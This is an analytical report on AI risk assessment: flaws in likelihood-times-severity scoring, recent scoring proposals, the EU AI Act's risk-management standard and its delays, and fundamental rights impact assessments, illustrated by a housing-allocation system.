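Canada's tool adds points, mostly for features of a system and its use. The British toolkit and many other risk scores multiply a rating for likelihood by a rating for severity, usually on a five-by-five grid, so different risks can get the same score. If an agency rates losses of $10,000 as 2 and losses of $10 million as 5, and rates chances of 0.1, 0.5 and 90 percent as 1, 2 and 5, then a 0.5 percent chance of losing $10 million and a 90 percent chance of losing $10,000 both score 10, although the expected losses are $50,000 and $9,000. A 0.1 percent chance of losing $10 million scores only 5, although its expected loss is $10,000.

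| Risk | Likelihood × severity | Score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% chance of losing $10 million | 2 × 5 | 10 | $50,000 |
| 90% chance of losing $10,000 | 5 × 2 | 10 | $9,000 |
| 0.1% chance of losing $10 million | 1 × 5 | 5 | $10,000 |

The first two risks have the same score, although the expected loss from the first is more than five times as large. The third has half the score of the second but a larger expected loss, so an agency that dealt with the highest scores first would wrongly deal with the second before the third.

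The mistake is treating ranks as quantities. A severity of 5 is worse than a severity of 2, but the ratings do not show by how much. Multiplication treats it as two and a half times as bad, when in this case it is a thousand times as bad. An agency that could absorb many small losses but not one of $10 million also has reason to put the first risk even further ahead than expected loss alone would.

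Adding the ratings instead of multiplying them fixes this if each step on both scales stands for a tenfold increase. Suppose severity runs from 1 ($1,000) to 5 ($10 million) and likelihood from 1 (0.01 percent) to 5 (certainty). A 1 percent chance of losing $1 million (likelihood 3, severity 4) and a 0.1 percent chance of losing $10 million (likelihood 2, severity 5) both have an expected loss of $10,000. Both pairs of ratings add up to 7, but multiplying them gives 12 and 10. Adding works only if somebody can match the ratings to probabilities and dollar amounts, and people often use ratings because they lack those figures.

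### The reliability of ratings

Better arithmetic would not help much if assessors disagreed about the ratings themselves. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures. The database's curators often gave the same incident different severity ratings, partly because they had incomplete information. An assessor rating a future harm knows less than a curator rating a past incident, and also has to judge how likely the harm is.

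Some errors are likely to make risk ratings too low. *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective* (Murphy and Matthews, 2026), a paper from the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), collects research on how people misjudge risk. Optimism leads teams to underestimate failure, and their later estimates tend to stay too close to their first guess. Teams also have an incentive to rate risks low, because a high rating may delay a launch or require more spending. Most of this research concerns human judgement and organisations in general, so it does not show how large the bias is in AI assessments. But the incentive clearly applies to a department that scores its own system.

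### Repairs proposed in 2025 and 2026

Murphy and Matthews want assessors to look for 64 observable factors instead of guessing a rating directly. To rate the likelihood of a biased ranking, for example, an assessor would check whether anyone has tested for bias, how diverse the applicants are and whether similar incidents have happened before. As a rule of thumb, a rating starts at 1 and goes up by one for each relevant factor. If a system has many users and holds data that are both very sensitive and very valuable, the impact of a leak is rated at least 4.

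This makes a rating easier to check, since a reviewer can ask for the evidence behind each factor. Assessors still have to decide what counts as "many" users, however, and the final formula is a multiplication:

risk = likelihood × impact × (1 − control effectiveness ÷ 5)

Suppose the housing agency rates both likelihood and impact at 3. If it rates control effectiveness at 3, the risk is 3.6. If it rates control effectiveness at 4, the risk is 1.8, so a one-step disagreement can halve the result. A rating of 5 makes the risk zero, however likely or severe the harm. The factors support the ratings for likelihood and impact, but the rating for controls still depends mainly on expert judgement.

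CORTEX, the scoring system from Muhammad and colleagues, uses more data and more elaborate mathematics. They sorted more than 1,200 reported incidents into 29 groups of vulnerabilities. The likelihood rating (L) depends on how often a group appears in the incident database, and the impact rating (I) on the kind of harm. With the settings in their worked examples, the formulas are:

U = 1 − e^(−3 × L × I ÷ 25)

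score = 0.35U + 0.15C + 0.15G + 0.10T + 0.10E + 0.15R

The other letters stand for the sensitivity of the setting (C), governance (G), technical exposure (T), the system's reach (E) and the risk left after safeguards (R), each between 0 and 1.

The curve has the same problem as the grid because it starts from the same product of likelihood and impact. Likelihood 5 with impact 4 and likelihood 4 with impact 5 both score 0.756. For a public chatbot, the five other terms add up to about 0.438, so even a vulnerability with a likelihood of zero gets that score. The highest possible ratings for likelihood and impact give only 0.770. The "critical" tier starts at 0.85, so no vulnerability in such a chatbot would count as critical unless the assessor changed the other values.

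Muhammad and colleagues also run the calculation many times with slightly different inputs, to show how uncertain each score is. For discriminatory outcomes, the median is 0.769 and 90 percent of the results fall below 0.783. The results are this close together mostly because they vary likelihood and impact by no more than 10 percent. If two experts disagree about whether an impact is 3 or 5, the real uncertainty is much larger. They acknowledge that impact scores depend heavily on expert judgement and that incident databases miss many cases.

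Vei and colleagues' method, AI Harmonics, uses a ranking of severity instead of numerical values, and it compares categories of harm rather than individual systems. They used 816 expert annotations of real incidents, each recording the kind of harm and who suffered it. The user ranks nine groups of people and organisations by how serious it is when AI harms them. A category scores high if most of its harm falls on groups near the top. In their example, political and economic harm scored highest, at 0.85, and financial and business harm scored lowest, at 0.51.

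An order is easier to agree on than a set of numbers, but the method still partly depends on numbers. The score is in effect an average of the groups' positions, which treats every step in the order as equally large. With three groups, a category whose harm falls half on the lowest group and half on the highest gets the same score as one whose harm falls entirely on the middle group, much like the tie on the five-by-five grid.

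The order of the groups can also greatly affect the scores. Vei and colleagues found that a few random swaps between neighbouring groups barely changed the ranking of categories, and that the top and bottom categories stayed in place even with 80 percent of the annotations deleted. But the score for physical harm ranged from 0.13 to 0.86 between the most and least favourable orders. Their sample order, which they call illustrative, places the public sector above vulnerable groups, so harm to the housing agency would count for more than harm to the families it delays.

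None of the three papers reports a test by outsiders or adoption by a regulator, company or public agency. Murphy and Matthews say their framework still needs trials in real organisations. Vei and colleagues have published their code and data, so others can at least repeat the analysis.

### The case for a rough score

A rough score can still be better than what it replaces. Without one, the housing agency would probably rely on an official's unwritten impression, which nobody can check. Murphy and Matthews argue that breaking a judgement into smaller questions makes assessors less likely to overlook something important. It also leaves a record that others can compare with what happened later.

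How accurate a score must be depends on its use. A city choosing which AI systems to examine first does not need to know the exact risk of each, as long as the most dangerous ones usually come near the top. Canada mostly uses its score this way, to decide how much scrutiny a system gets. If the housing system's score is too high, the agency has to complete some extra training and approval steps, but if it is too low, families may lose the guarantee that a person decides their case. Scoring too low is the worse mistake, so it would make sense to treat unknown answers as high risk and to apply the next level's requirements to systems just below a boundary.

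The Treasury Board could also check how well the score works. Departments already have to monitor their systems' outcomes and publish information on how effective they are. If the Board compared those results with the original questionnaires, it could see whether Level III systems cause more harm than Level I systems, and which questions predicted the harm.

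## The European standard for managing the risks of high-risk AI

The European Union's AI Act sorts AI systems by what people use them for, rather than by a score, as Canada does for government systems. The Act bans a few uses as unacceptably risky, sets detailed duties for high-risk systems, requires openness about some others, such as chatbots, and leaves the rest largely unregulated.

A system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a safety component of a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a machine or a medical device, or its use may be listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. The housing system would very probably count as high-risk, because Annex III includes AI that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits.

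The provider must manage the risk. The provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and then sells it or puts it into service under its own name. If the housing agency buys its ranking system, the vendor has to assess the risk. The vendor knows the model better than the agency does but knows less about how busy caseworkers will use the ranking.

### Sorting by use

The law professor Martin Ebers argues in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that this sorting is not a real risk assessment, because nobody looks at the risk of the particular system. A tool that finds duplicate records can fall under Annex III just because a public authority uses it in a listed area. Robots that chat with elderly people in care usually fall outside the high-risk rules unless they count as medical devices, even though they may affect those people's health.

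Ebers also concludes that the high-risk categories in Annex III are a political compromise and largely arbitrary. The Act requires the Commission to consider certain criteria when it changes Annex III, such as whether a use has already caused harm, how much people depend on the system's output and whether anyone can reverse the result. But no official document explains how these criteria produced the original list. The Commission admitted at the time that good evidence of harm from AI was scarce, and Parliament and the member states then added more uses with little or no justification. CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, supported the research, but the missing explanation is a real weakness regardless.

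The best argument for a fixed list is legal certainty. A vendor can read Annex III before writing any code and get a good idea of whether the duties will apply. If the category depended on each system's estimated risk, vendors would need an agreed way to estimate that risk to find out which rules to follow, and no such method exists. Two companies with nearly identical products could end up in different categories. Vendors would also have a reason to underestimate the risk, as Canadian departments have when they score their own systems.

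The Act lets providers avoid the high-risk duties if they show and document that their system poses no significant risk, and the maker of the duplicate finder could do this. Ebers objects that this puts the burden of proof on the provider. That burden seems fair in exchange for a list that most providers can apply without estimating risk.

Ebers is right that little evidence supports the list, but the list mainly determines who must later carry out a risk assessment under Article 9.

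### Article 9 and the role of standards

Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage its risks for as long as the system exists. The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them for intended use and foreseeable misuse, and take measures against them. It must also test the system against metrics and probability thresholds set beforehand. The residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk must be "judged to be acceptable".

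Article 9 contains no method for making the estimates, no values for the thresholds and no definition of "acceptable". Legislators deliberately left these out. Since 1985, EU product laws have stated only "essential requirements" and left the technical details to European standards, as the European Commission explained in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Specialists write these standards and can revise them without a new law.

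The specialists who write the AI standards sit on Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, set up in June 2021. The Commission reviews each finished standard. If the Commission approves the standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that providers who follow it comply with the requirements it covers. A provider may use another method, but must then show that the method satisfies the Act.

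The committee could have started from an international standard, but the existing ones had a different purpose. The European Commission considered whether ISO/IEC 42001, the certifiable management standard, could meet the Act's requirement for a quality management system, but rejected it because of "foundational differences" over what risk means. JTC 21 also turned down an offer to develop its risk management standard jointly with ISO and IEC because of the particular European context, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024). It wrote its own draft European standard, prEN 18228, instead.

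### The draft of May 2026

CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft that went out for comment in May, uses the safety definition of risk from ISO/IEC Guide 51, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. It excludes risks to the organisation itself, so the housing vendor would have to count the eighty delayed families even if none of them complained.

The provider's top management first adopts a policy for deciding which risks are acceptable. The provider then sets criteria for individual residual risks and for the overall residual risk. Starting with criteria is better than the approach NIST's framework allows, where an organisation may set its risk tolerance after it has seen the results.

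Risk analysis comes next. The provider describes what the system is for and how people might foreseeably misuse it, whether deliberately or not. A manager who rejects the bottom fifth of the list unread is an example. The provider then works through a chain of four links, which the housing case can illustrate:

| Link | Housing example |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The model undervalues applicants with irregular pay |
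| Risk scenario | An urgent family with irregular pay applies in a busy month |
| Hazardous situation | The family is near the bottom of a list that caseworkers will not finish |
| Harm | The family loses its home |

Separating these links shows where a safeguard could break the chain. The vendor could retrain the model, or the agency could hire temporary staff in busy months.

The provider estimates each risk, compares it with the criteria and tests the system, in real conditions if necessary. It then chooses controls in a fixed order of preference. In product safety, this order is usually safer design first, protective measures second and warnings last, so a vendor should not just tell caseworkers to be careful if it could fix the model. The provider checks that the controls work, then evaluates the remaining risk, first from each hazard and then overall. After launch, it collects information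 about the system's performance and acts on what it learns. It keeps the records in a risk management file.

The draft is much closer to a working method than most questionnaires that Xia and colleagues collected in 2022. An engineer could follow it from start to finish, and a reviewer could use the file to find where two assessments diverged. Whether two engineers would reach the same verdict depends mostly on the criteria.

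### Who decides what is acceptable

On the criteria, the draft is explicit. Providers must establish "objective criteria for risk acceptability", but the standard "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

This is normal for a general product-safety standard. ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, works the same way, and JTC 21 borrowed some of its vocabulary. The medical standard applies to everything from thermometers to heart valves, so no single limit would fit, as with NIST's framework. Limits can also become outdated as products improve, and engineers on a committee have no special authority to decide how much harm the public should accept.

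Medical device makers can work with a standard that sets no limit on acceptable risk because they have other sources of guidance. For example, a company that makes a pump to deliver drugs into a patient's vein can look at how often rival pumps fail, technical standards for pumps and clinical studies. The people who review its file have seen other pumps, so they would notice if the company declared ten times the usual failure rate acceptable.

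The company can also weigh the risk against the benefit. Ebers points out that EU law on medical devices accepts some risks if the benefits outweigh them, but that it is unclear whether the AI Act does too. ISO 14971 has a separate step for this comparison, and the AI draft has no step of that name. The omission matters for the housing system, which delays 80 urgent families a year, compared with 130 if caseworkers decided alone. A vendor has a good case for selling the system if it may count the fifty fewer delays, but if it may consider only harm, it has to justify the 80 that remain.

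Even if the Act allows the comparison, it is easier to make in medicine, where a patient who bears the risk of a drug pump also gets the drug. In the housing case, some families get help sooner and others wait longer, so a net benefit does not compensate the families who wait longer.

The housing vendor also has fewer precedents. The draft requires providers to consider the "generally acknowledged state of the art", which it defines as what people currently and generally accept as good practice. This helps only if such a practice exists. Rival vendors may not publish their error rates, and agencies may have no records of how well caseworkers did on their own.

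The word "objective" does not solve the problem either, because the draft defines objective evidence as data that support the existence or truth of something. Such data can show how many families the system delays, but they cannot settle what number is too many.

Suppose two vendors build the same ranking system. One judges it by the northern housing agency's criterion (fewer delays in total) and sells the system, while the other uses the southern agency's criterion (no group worse off) and withdraws it. Both criteria seem objective because anyone could check them against the data. Unless discrimination law or the draft's annex on fundamental rights rules out the first criterion, both vendors could follow the standard and still reach opposite verdicts.

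The draft still improves on a voluntary framework. A provider that uses it has to write down a criterion and support it with evidence, and the authorities that enforce the Act can ask to see both. If one provider's criterion is much looser than its competitors', the authorities can ask why. Over the years, such comparisons could create a body of accepted practice like the one that already exists for medical devices.

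It is less certain that the draft will satisfy the Commission. Officials will review it using a checklist that the Commission agreed with CEN and CENELEC. The Commission says the checklist calls for reproducible tests and wording that leaves "no room for arbitrary choices". The draft lets each company choose its own limit, which seems hard to reconcile with those requirements, although the Commission could argue that a documented and justified choice is not arbitrary.

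Standards for particular uses could set the missing limits. According to the draft, other standards or laws may require specific methods for particular systems. A standard for benefit systems could set a maximum number of delays, and the two vendors would then have to reach the same verdict.

### Combining different risks

The draft includes an evaluation of overall residual risk because a system can pass every individual check and still do too much harm. Suppose the housing vendor accepts any hazard that delays no more than 20 urgent families a year. It traces the 80 delays to five hazards that each delay 16 families. All five pass, but 80 families still wait too long.

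The result also depends on how the vendor divides the hazards. A scanner fault that delays 30 families would fail the check. If the vendor lists it as two faults, one with handwritten forms and one with creased forms, each delaying 15 families, both pass.

Delays are easy to add up, as long as each family is counted only once. Nuclear engineers can often add up the risks of very different accidents, because they can express each one as a risk of death. But AI systems cause different kinds of harm. The housing system might delay families, treat second-language applicants worse than others and leak applicants' medical records. There is no agreed way to weigh a month's delay against a leaked record.

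Reducing one risk can increase another. If the vendor collects data on applicants' first language, it can detect unequal treatment more easily, but a leak would expose more about each person. Ebers describes a similar conflict in medicine, where some of the most accurate AI systems are also the hardest to explain. A provider in this position cannot minimise every risk at once, so it needs a way to compare them.

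Several simple rules are available, and they can give different answers. Suppose the vendor has two versions of its system and scores three risks from 1 (low) to 5 (high).

| Risk | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Long delays | 2 | 4 |
| Unequal treatment | 5 | 4 |
| Data leaks | 2 | 4 |
| Highest score | 5 | 4 |
| Average score | 3 | 4 |

If the vendor goes by the highest score, version B is safer. If it goes by the average, version A is safer. The vendor could also give unequal treatment a weight of *w* and split the rest between the other two risks. Version A then scores:

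5*w* + 2(1 − *w*) = 2 + 3*w*

Version B scores 4 whatever the weight, so version A rates as safer only if *w* is below two-thirds. A vendor that wanted to sell version A could choose a weight of 60 percent and truthfully say that it had given unequal treatment more weight than the other two risks together.

Each rule for combining scores has a drawback. Averaging can hide a serious harm behind two low scores, and it treats ratings as quantities, as many risk matrices do. Using the highest score avoids hiding the serious harm, but it gives a system with scores of 5, 1 and 1 the same result as one with three 5s. Weights can reflect what matters most in a given use, but somebody has to choose them, and weights that suit a benefits office would not suit a hospital.

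No method of combining AI risks has general support. The draft standard requires providers to set criteria for overall risk, as they must for individual risks. This makes them consider the total, but it also lets them decide how to add up the harms of a system they want to sell.

### Missed deadlines

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, before the Act was final, to deliver the standards by April 2025. The organisations missed that deadline. The Commission updated its request in June 2025 and moved the deadline to August, which they also missed, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

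The drafts also had substantive problems. About a dozen officials reviewed all of them in February 2025 and, according to the European Commission, criticized the level of detail in the technical requirements, the structure and scope of the standards, and how they fitted together.

In October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC took exceptional steps to speed up the work, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. These included having a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts. The boards also allowed a draft to skip the usual formal vote if it won approval at its public enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies vote and send comments.

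The shortcut saves time but makes comments less useful, because JTC 21 would deal with comments on an approved draft only in the next version of the standard. If the shortcut applies to prEN 18228 and the national bodies approve the draft, even a convincing objection to its approach to acceptable risk would have to wait for a second edition.

The first draft to test the new procedure was prEN 18286, a companion draft that sets out the quality management system a provider needs under the Act, meaning the procedures and responsibilities by which it ensures compliance. In the enquiry that closed in January 2026, too few national bodies voted for the draft, and those that did represented too small a share of the population, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). National bodies and others sent 1,288 comments, and JTC 21 scheduled a five-day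 meeting in London in March to settle the remaining disputes.

CEN and CENELEC published the quality management standard as EN 18286 in October 2026, which shows that the committee can recover from a failed enquiry within a year. But this is weak evidence of how prEN 18228 will fare, because national bodies can agree that a company should have procedures and a responsible manager without agreeing how much harm its product may do.

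JTC 21 finalised the draft of prEN 18228 in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission before the enquiry. Finland's national consultation ran from 10 May to 9 July 2026, according to the Finnish standards body SFS (2026), and Germany's from 11 September to 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). CEN and CENELEC do not appear to have published an overall result by early December, so it is not yet clear whether the draft has the support it needs.

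### The postponed duties

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, when the standards were still unfinished. In November 2025 the Commission proposed linking the start to the availability of standards and other support, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported. In 2026 Parliament and the member states delayed the rules through an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (the Digital Omnibus on AI), citing the missing standards as one reason.

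| High-risk systems | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as public benefits | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under EU safety law, such as machines | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Article 9 therefore does not apply to the housing vendor until December 2027. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and that the EU has only given itself more time. Raposo mainly objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, but the point about time also holds for people who want strict rules. The delay would help if the standard only needed finishing, but a finished version of the current draft would still leave providers to set acceptable risk levels.

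If the standards are late again or turn out to be inadequate, the European Commission can issue guidance or write its own "common specifications". In February 2026 it said it had no plans for such specifications but would reconsider if the finished standards did not meet the Act's requirements.

### Who writes the standard

A standard that affects people's rights needs support from more than the companies that will use it. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the work on AI standards. It wanted the experts' employers and the committee's minutes made public, and it wanted consultants to name their clients.

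JTC 21 had surveyed its participants that spring. Of the 195 eligible people, 146 (75 percent) responded, although ETUC cautions that the sample may not be representative. The European Commission cites the results as showing that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts.

This evidence counts against the claim that industry has a majority, but it does not show who has the most influence. "Independents" could include consultants who work for technology companies, which is why the request about their clients matters. A large company can pay someone to work on drafts full-time, while a charity may send one person to an occasional meeting. Participation is also uneven. According to the Commission, the consumer group ANEC has experts in every working group, whereas the environmental coalition ECOS mostly seems to follow the work without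 joining the technical discussions.

Some groups outside big business do hold important positions. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller companies, leads the working group responsible for prEN 18228, and the trade union confederation leads the group on inclusiveness. The EU helps fund their standards work in all fields, giving an average of €1.37 million a year to ANEC and €366,000 to the unions. The Commission argues that industry should have a central role because the work requires technical expertise and companies are the standards' main users. This is a good argument for giving industry a central role in deciding how to test a model, but engineers have no special expertise in deciding how long a family should wait for help with its rent.

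Outsiders cannot easily check any of this. JTC 21's agendas, minutes and membership are not public, according to the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter of April 2026. The Commission itself has no list of the experts' employers. It argues that the public's right to see the law does not cover the committee's papers, because a draft is not yet part of EU law. It also argues that publishing the papers would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

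The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration. The Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, and it reviews the substance of their standards before approving them. But she also suggested several ways to increase openness, which the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced two days later. If CEN and CENELEC published the minutes, outsiders could see whether anyone on the committee had proposed a limit on acceptable risk, and who had opposed it.

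## Assessing risks to fundamental rights

The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, and applies this definition to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. Engineers have long used the definition for injuries, but lawyers disagree about whether it suits rights such as privacy or equal treatment, because judges do not estimate risk when they hear complaints about rights. If the definition does not suit them, assessors lack both an agreed way to measure harm to rights and an agreed limit on it.

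### Violations and interferences

On one view, a right is either violated or not, and breaking a norm is enough to violate it, even if nobody can show harm. Malgieri and Santos (2025), in *Assessing the (severity of) impacts on fundamental rights*, attribute this view to the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt. Suppose a housing official reads an applicant's medical file out of curiosity and tells nobody. The official has invaded the applicant's privacy, but an assessor looking for damage would find almost none, because the applicant loses no money, health or benefit.

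Malgieri and Santos agree that a search for measurable damage finds financial losses and injuries but misses much else. But a yes-or-no test for violations is little help before launch, when nothing has happened and no judge has ruled. They therefore distinguish a violation from an interference, which comes in degrees. Staring at someone in a crowd interferes slightly with their private life. Filming them there interferes more, filming them in their living room more still, and filming them in the toilet is among the worst cases. If someone complains, a court decides whether the interference was bad enough to be a violation.

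EU legislation does not settle the dispute. Malgieri and Santos count four wordings for similar ideas in three laws. The AI Act alone uses both "risk of harm" and "impact on fundamental rights".

### How courts test an interference

The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights lets authorities limit most rights on certain conditions, which judges examine in turn. The limit must have a basis in law and a legitimate aim. It must be necessary, meaning that no milder measure would achieve the aim as well. It must also be proportionate, meaning that the aim is important enough to justify what people lose. A few rights, such as the right not to be tortured, allow no limits.

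Suppose the housing agency wants to buy phone location data to check that applicants live where they say they do. If no law allows this, the purchase fails the first condition, however much fraud it would catch. If a law does allow it, preventing fraud is a legitimate aim, but the judges would then ask whether a utility bill would prove the address just as well. They would only weigh the intrusion against the fraud prevented if the bill were weaker proof.

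A risk score lets a low probability offset a high severity, but a court will not accept a strong aim in place of a missing legal basis. Buying location data is also certain to interfere with every applicant's privacy, even if it never leads to a wrong decision, so there is no probability to multiply the severity by. The agency has to justify that interference, whereas a low score on a risk matrix is usually accepted without further discussion.

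Both approaches consider severity, but judges compare it with the importance of the aim instead of multiplying it by a probability. In *La Quadrature du Net*, a 2020 case about phone and internet records, the EU's Court of Justice wrote of "measuring the seriousness of the interference" and checking that the public aim was important enough to match it. In *Tele2 Sverige*, it held that only the fight against serious crime could justify a law requiring companies to keep traffic and location data, and that even this aim did not justify keeping everyone's data.

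### A small risk and a possible case of discrimination

Suppose the housing agency also lets the system refuse the lowest-ranked applications. A trial then finds that it wrongly refuses 3 percent of the people who filled in the form in a second language and 1 percent of everyone else. The table shows both groups' scores on the British toolkit's scales, with a wrongful refusal counted as at least as bad as a long delay.

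| | Second-language applicants | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants per year | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Wrongful refusals | 30 | 90 |
| Rate | 3% | 1% |
| Likelihood score (under 5% scores 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Impact score | 5 | 5 |
| Risk score | 5 out of 25 | 5 out of 25 |

The gap of two percentage points disappears from the scores because both rates fall into the lowest band. If the system spread the same 120 wrongful refusals evenly, each group's rate would be 1.2 percent and the scores would not change.

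In a discrimination case, the gap in refusal rates would be the main evidence. The EU's Racial Equality Directive of 2000 prohibits seemingly neutral rules that put people of a particular ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the rules are an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. The directive covers ethnic origin, not language, but if most second-language applicants belong to ethnic minorities, a refusal rate three times as high as everyone else's could point to indirect discrimination. The directive does not set a percentage below which a disadvantage is acceptable.

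The agency would then have to justify the refusals. Faster decisions are a legitimate aim. But suppose the system refuses 240 second-language applications a year and a caseworker could reread each in fifteen minutes. Rereading them all would take 60 hours a year, so a judge might well conclude that the agency did not need to refuse those families without a caseworker's review.

The matrix can also produce a higher score when the legal claim of discrimination is weaker. If the system wrongly refused 10 percent of both groups, the risk score would double to 10, but there would be no gap between the groups to support a discrimination claim, so applicants would have to complain on other grounds.

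### Whether to score, weigh or rule out

Some scholars think better scales would solve the problem. Malgieri and Santos propose a catalogue of parameters for severity that covers objective consequences, how people perceive the interference with their rights, and its effects on individuals, groups and society. They put severity before likelihood because an assessor must know what the event is before estimating how often it will occur. They object that many existing methods define severity only with synonyms such as "gravity" or "magnitude". Alessandro Mantelero, another legal scholar, accepts that many of the variables cannot be measured and relies on experts who know the case law to place each risk within a range.

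Karen Yeung and Lee Bygrave keep the idea of uncertainty but apply it to the law. When a technology is new, nobody knows whether a court would find a violation, and they recommend more caution the closer a practice comes to a clear violation. Malgieri and Santos reply that this leaves open who decides what counts as a clear violation. An agency might also confuse the chance that a practice is unlawful with the chance that somebody sues over it. A lawsuit is probably less likely when the people affected are poor.

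A second group of approaches estimates the risk to rights first, then separately judges whether it is justified. *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), does this in four steps. Assessors describe the system, identify the people it may affect, and estimate how severe and likely the impact on each right would be after safeguards. They then judge whether the interference is necessary and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk, including by comparing the system with ways of reaching the same goal without AI. FRA adds that companies and agencies can assess risks to rights, but only courts can decide whether a violation has occurred.

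Others hold that no benefit can justify certain interferences with human rights. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a civil society organisation, argued in *Evaluating the Risk of AI Systems to Human Rights* (2021) that systems whose consequences are inherently incompatible with human rights should face a ban or moratorium, and that a risk approach suits only the rest. ECNL also wants assessors to rate uncertain risks higher, the opposite of Canada's rule for unknown answers.

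An assessor can combine these positions by first ruling out prohibited practices, then estimating and weighing the remaining risks. For the housing agency, the most useful part seems to be separating the estimate from the judgment about it. The agency needs the two refusal rates to know that there is a gap, and then the legal test to know why the gap matters.

### The assessment under Article 27

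Article 27 of the AI Act requires some deployers, the Act's term for organisations that use an AI system, to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. The requirement covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and certain banks and insurers. This assessment complements the vendor's own assessment under Article 9. The duty was due to start in August 2026 with the other rules for high-risk systems, which the EU has since postponed.

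FRA lists six things that the assessment must cover. The housing agency could fill them in like this:

| Required content | Housing agency's answer |
|---|---|
| How the agency will use the system | To rank applications and refuse the lowest-ranked |
| Period and frequency of use | Every working day for two years |
| People likely to be affected | All applicants, especially those who write in a second language |
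| Specific risks of harm | Wrongful refusal (3% in that group, 1% among others) |
| Human oversight | A caseworker checks a sample of refusals |
| Measures if the risks materialise | Appeals, back payments and an end to automatic refusals |

The agency can reuse parts of its data protection assessment and the vendor's documents. It sends the results to the authority that supervises the market and enters a summary in a public EU database, with exceptions for areas such as policing and migration. But the six items don't include a judgement on whether the risk is acceptable. The agency could complete the table truthfully and then deploy a system that discriminates, although discrimination law would still apply.

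*A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, which ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights published in December 2025, adds the missing decision about whether to deploy. According to the guide, the assessment must inform that decision instead of justifying it afterwards, and treating the assessment as a checklist would be dangerous. ECNL's training module, *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, divides the process into five phases, with consultation running alongside the other four.

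In the planning phase, the housing agency would decide who carries out the assessment, whom to consult and which uses to cover. In the second phase, it would use scenarios to find risks to rights. For welfare systems, ECNL suggests that migrant organisations could point out language barriers, mismatched documents and informal housing arrangements. The agency would estimate the severity and likelihood of each scenario and choose safeguards. Suppose that rereading the refused second-language applications would cut wrongful refusals in that group from 30 to 12, or 1.2 percent.

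In the third phase, the agency decides whether to deploy the system, given the remaining risk and proportionality. ECNL expects a strong assessment to discuss less intrusive options, including using no AI at all. One option is to keep the ranking and drop the automatic refusals. If the ranking alone saves most of the caseworkers' time, it is hard to argue that the refusals are necessary, even with the smaller gap. The agency would then publish a summary, and in the fourth phase it would monitor whether the safeguards work. Consultation continues throughout, although the AI Act only encourages it.

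The process gives a fairly clear answer here because a milder option is available. The northern and southern agencies face a harder case, since the ranking itself cuts total delays from 130 to 80 but triples them among second-language applicants. Under the guide, both agencies would have to consider necessity and proportionality, which NIST's framework does not require. They could still differ on how to weigh the 50 fewer delays against the wider gap.

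In December 2025, the AI Office, the Commission's body for overseeing AI, was still developing an official template with help from FRA. The assessments would be much more useful if the template included the final judgement as well as the six items.

### HUDERIA

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has developed a voluntary method called HUDERIA for assessing an AI system's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Both companies and public bodies can use it. The *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) has four parts.

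In the first part, assessors analyse the system's context. They describe the system, look for risk factors in its purpose, design and deployment, and list the rights it could affect. They then make an initial estimate of how serious each harm would be (scale), how many people it would affect and for how long (scope), how far it could be undone (reversibility) and how probable it is. Scale, scope and reversibility together make up severity. Finally, assessors screen out low-risk systems that need no further work and consider whether the system should be built or used at all. To help with this, they use a set of "zero questions", such as whether existing processes would solve the problem better and whether the effects would be fair across groups.

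The second part is a consultation with the people affected. Assessors identify them, set its aims and choose a suitable method. They also examine how their own background may limit what they notice. In the third part, they return to the list of harms, work out how each could happen and estimate the four variables in more detail. The last part is a plan for preventing or reducing the harms and, where appropriate, giving people a remedy. Assessors then review the results as the system or its surroundings change.

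Two features would help the housing agency. The first is that assessors consider what share of each vulnerable group a system harms, so the rates of 3 and 1 percent would appear side by side. The second is reversibility, which separates cases that a matrix may treat alike. A back payment largely makes up for a benefit that arrives six weeks late, but it does not return a home to a family evicted in the meantime.

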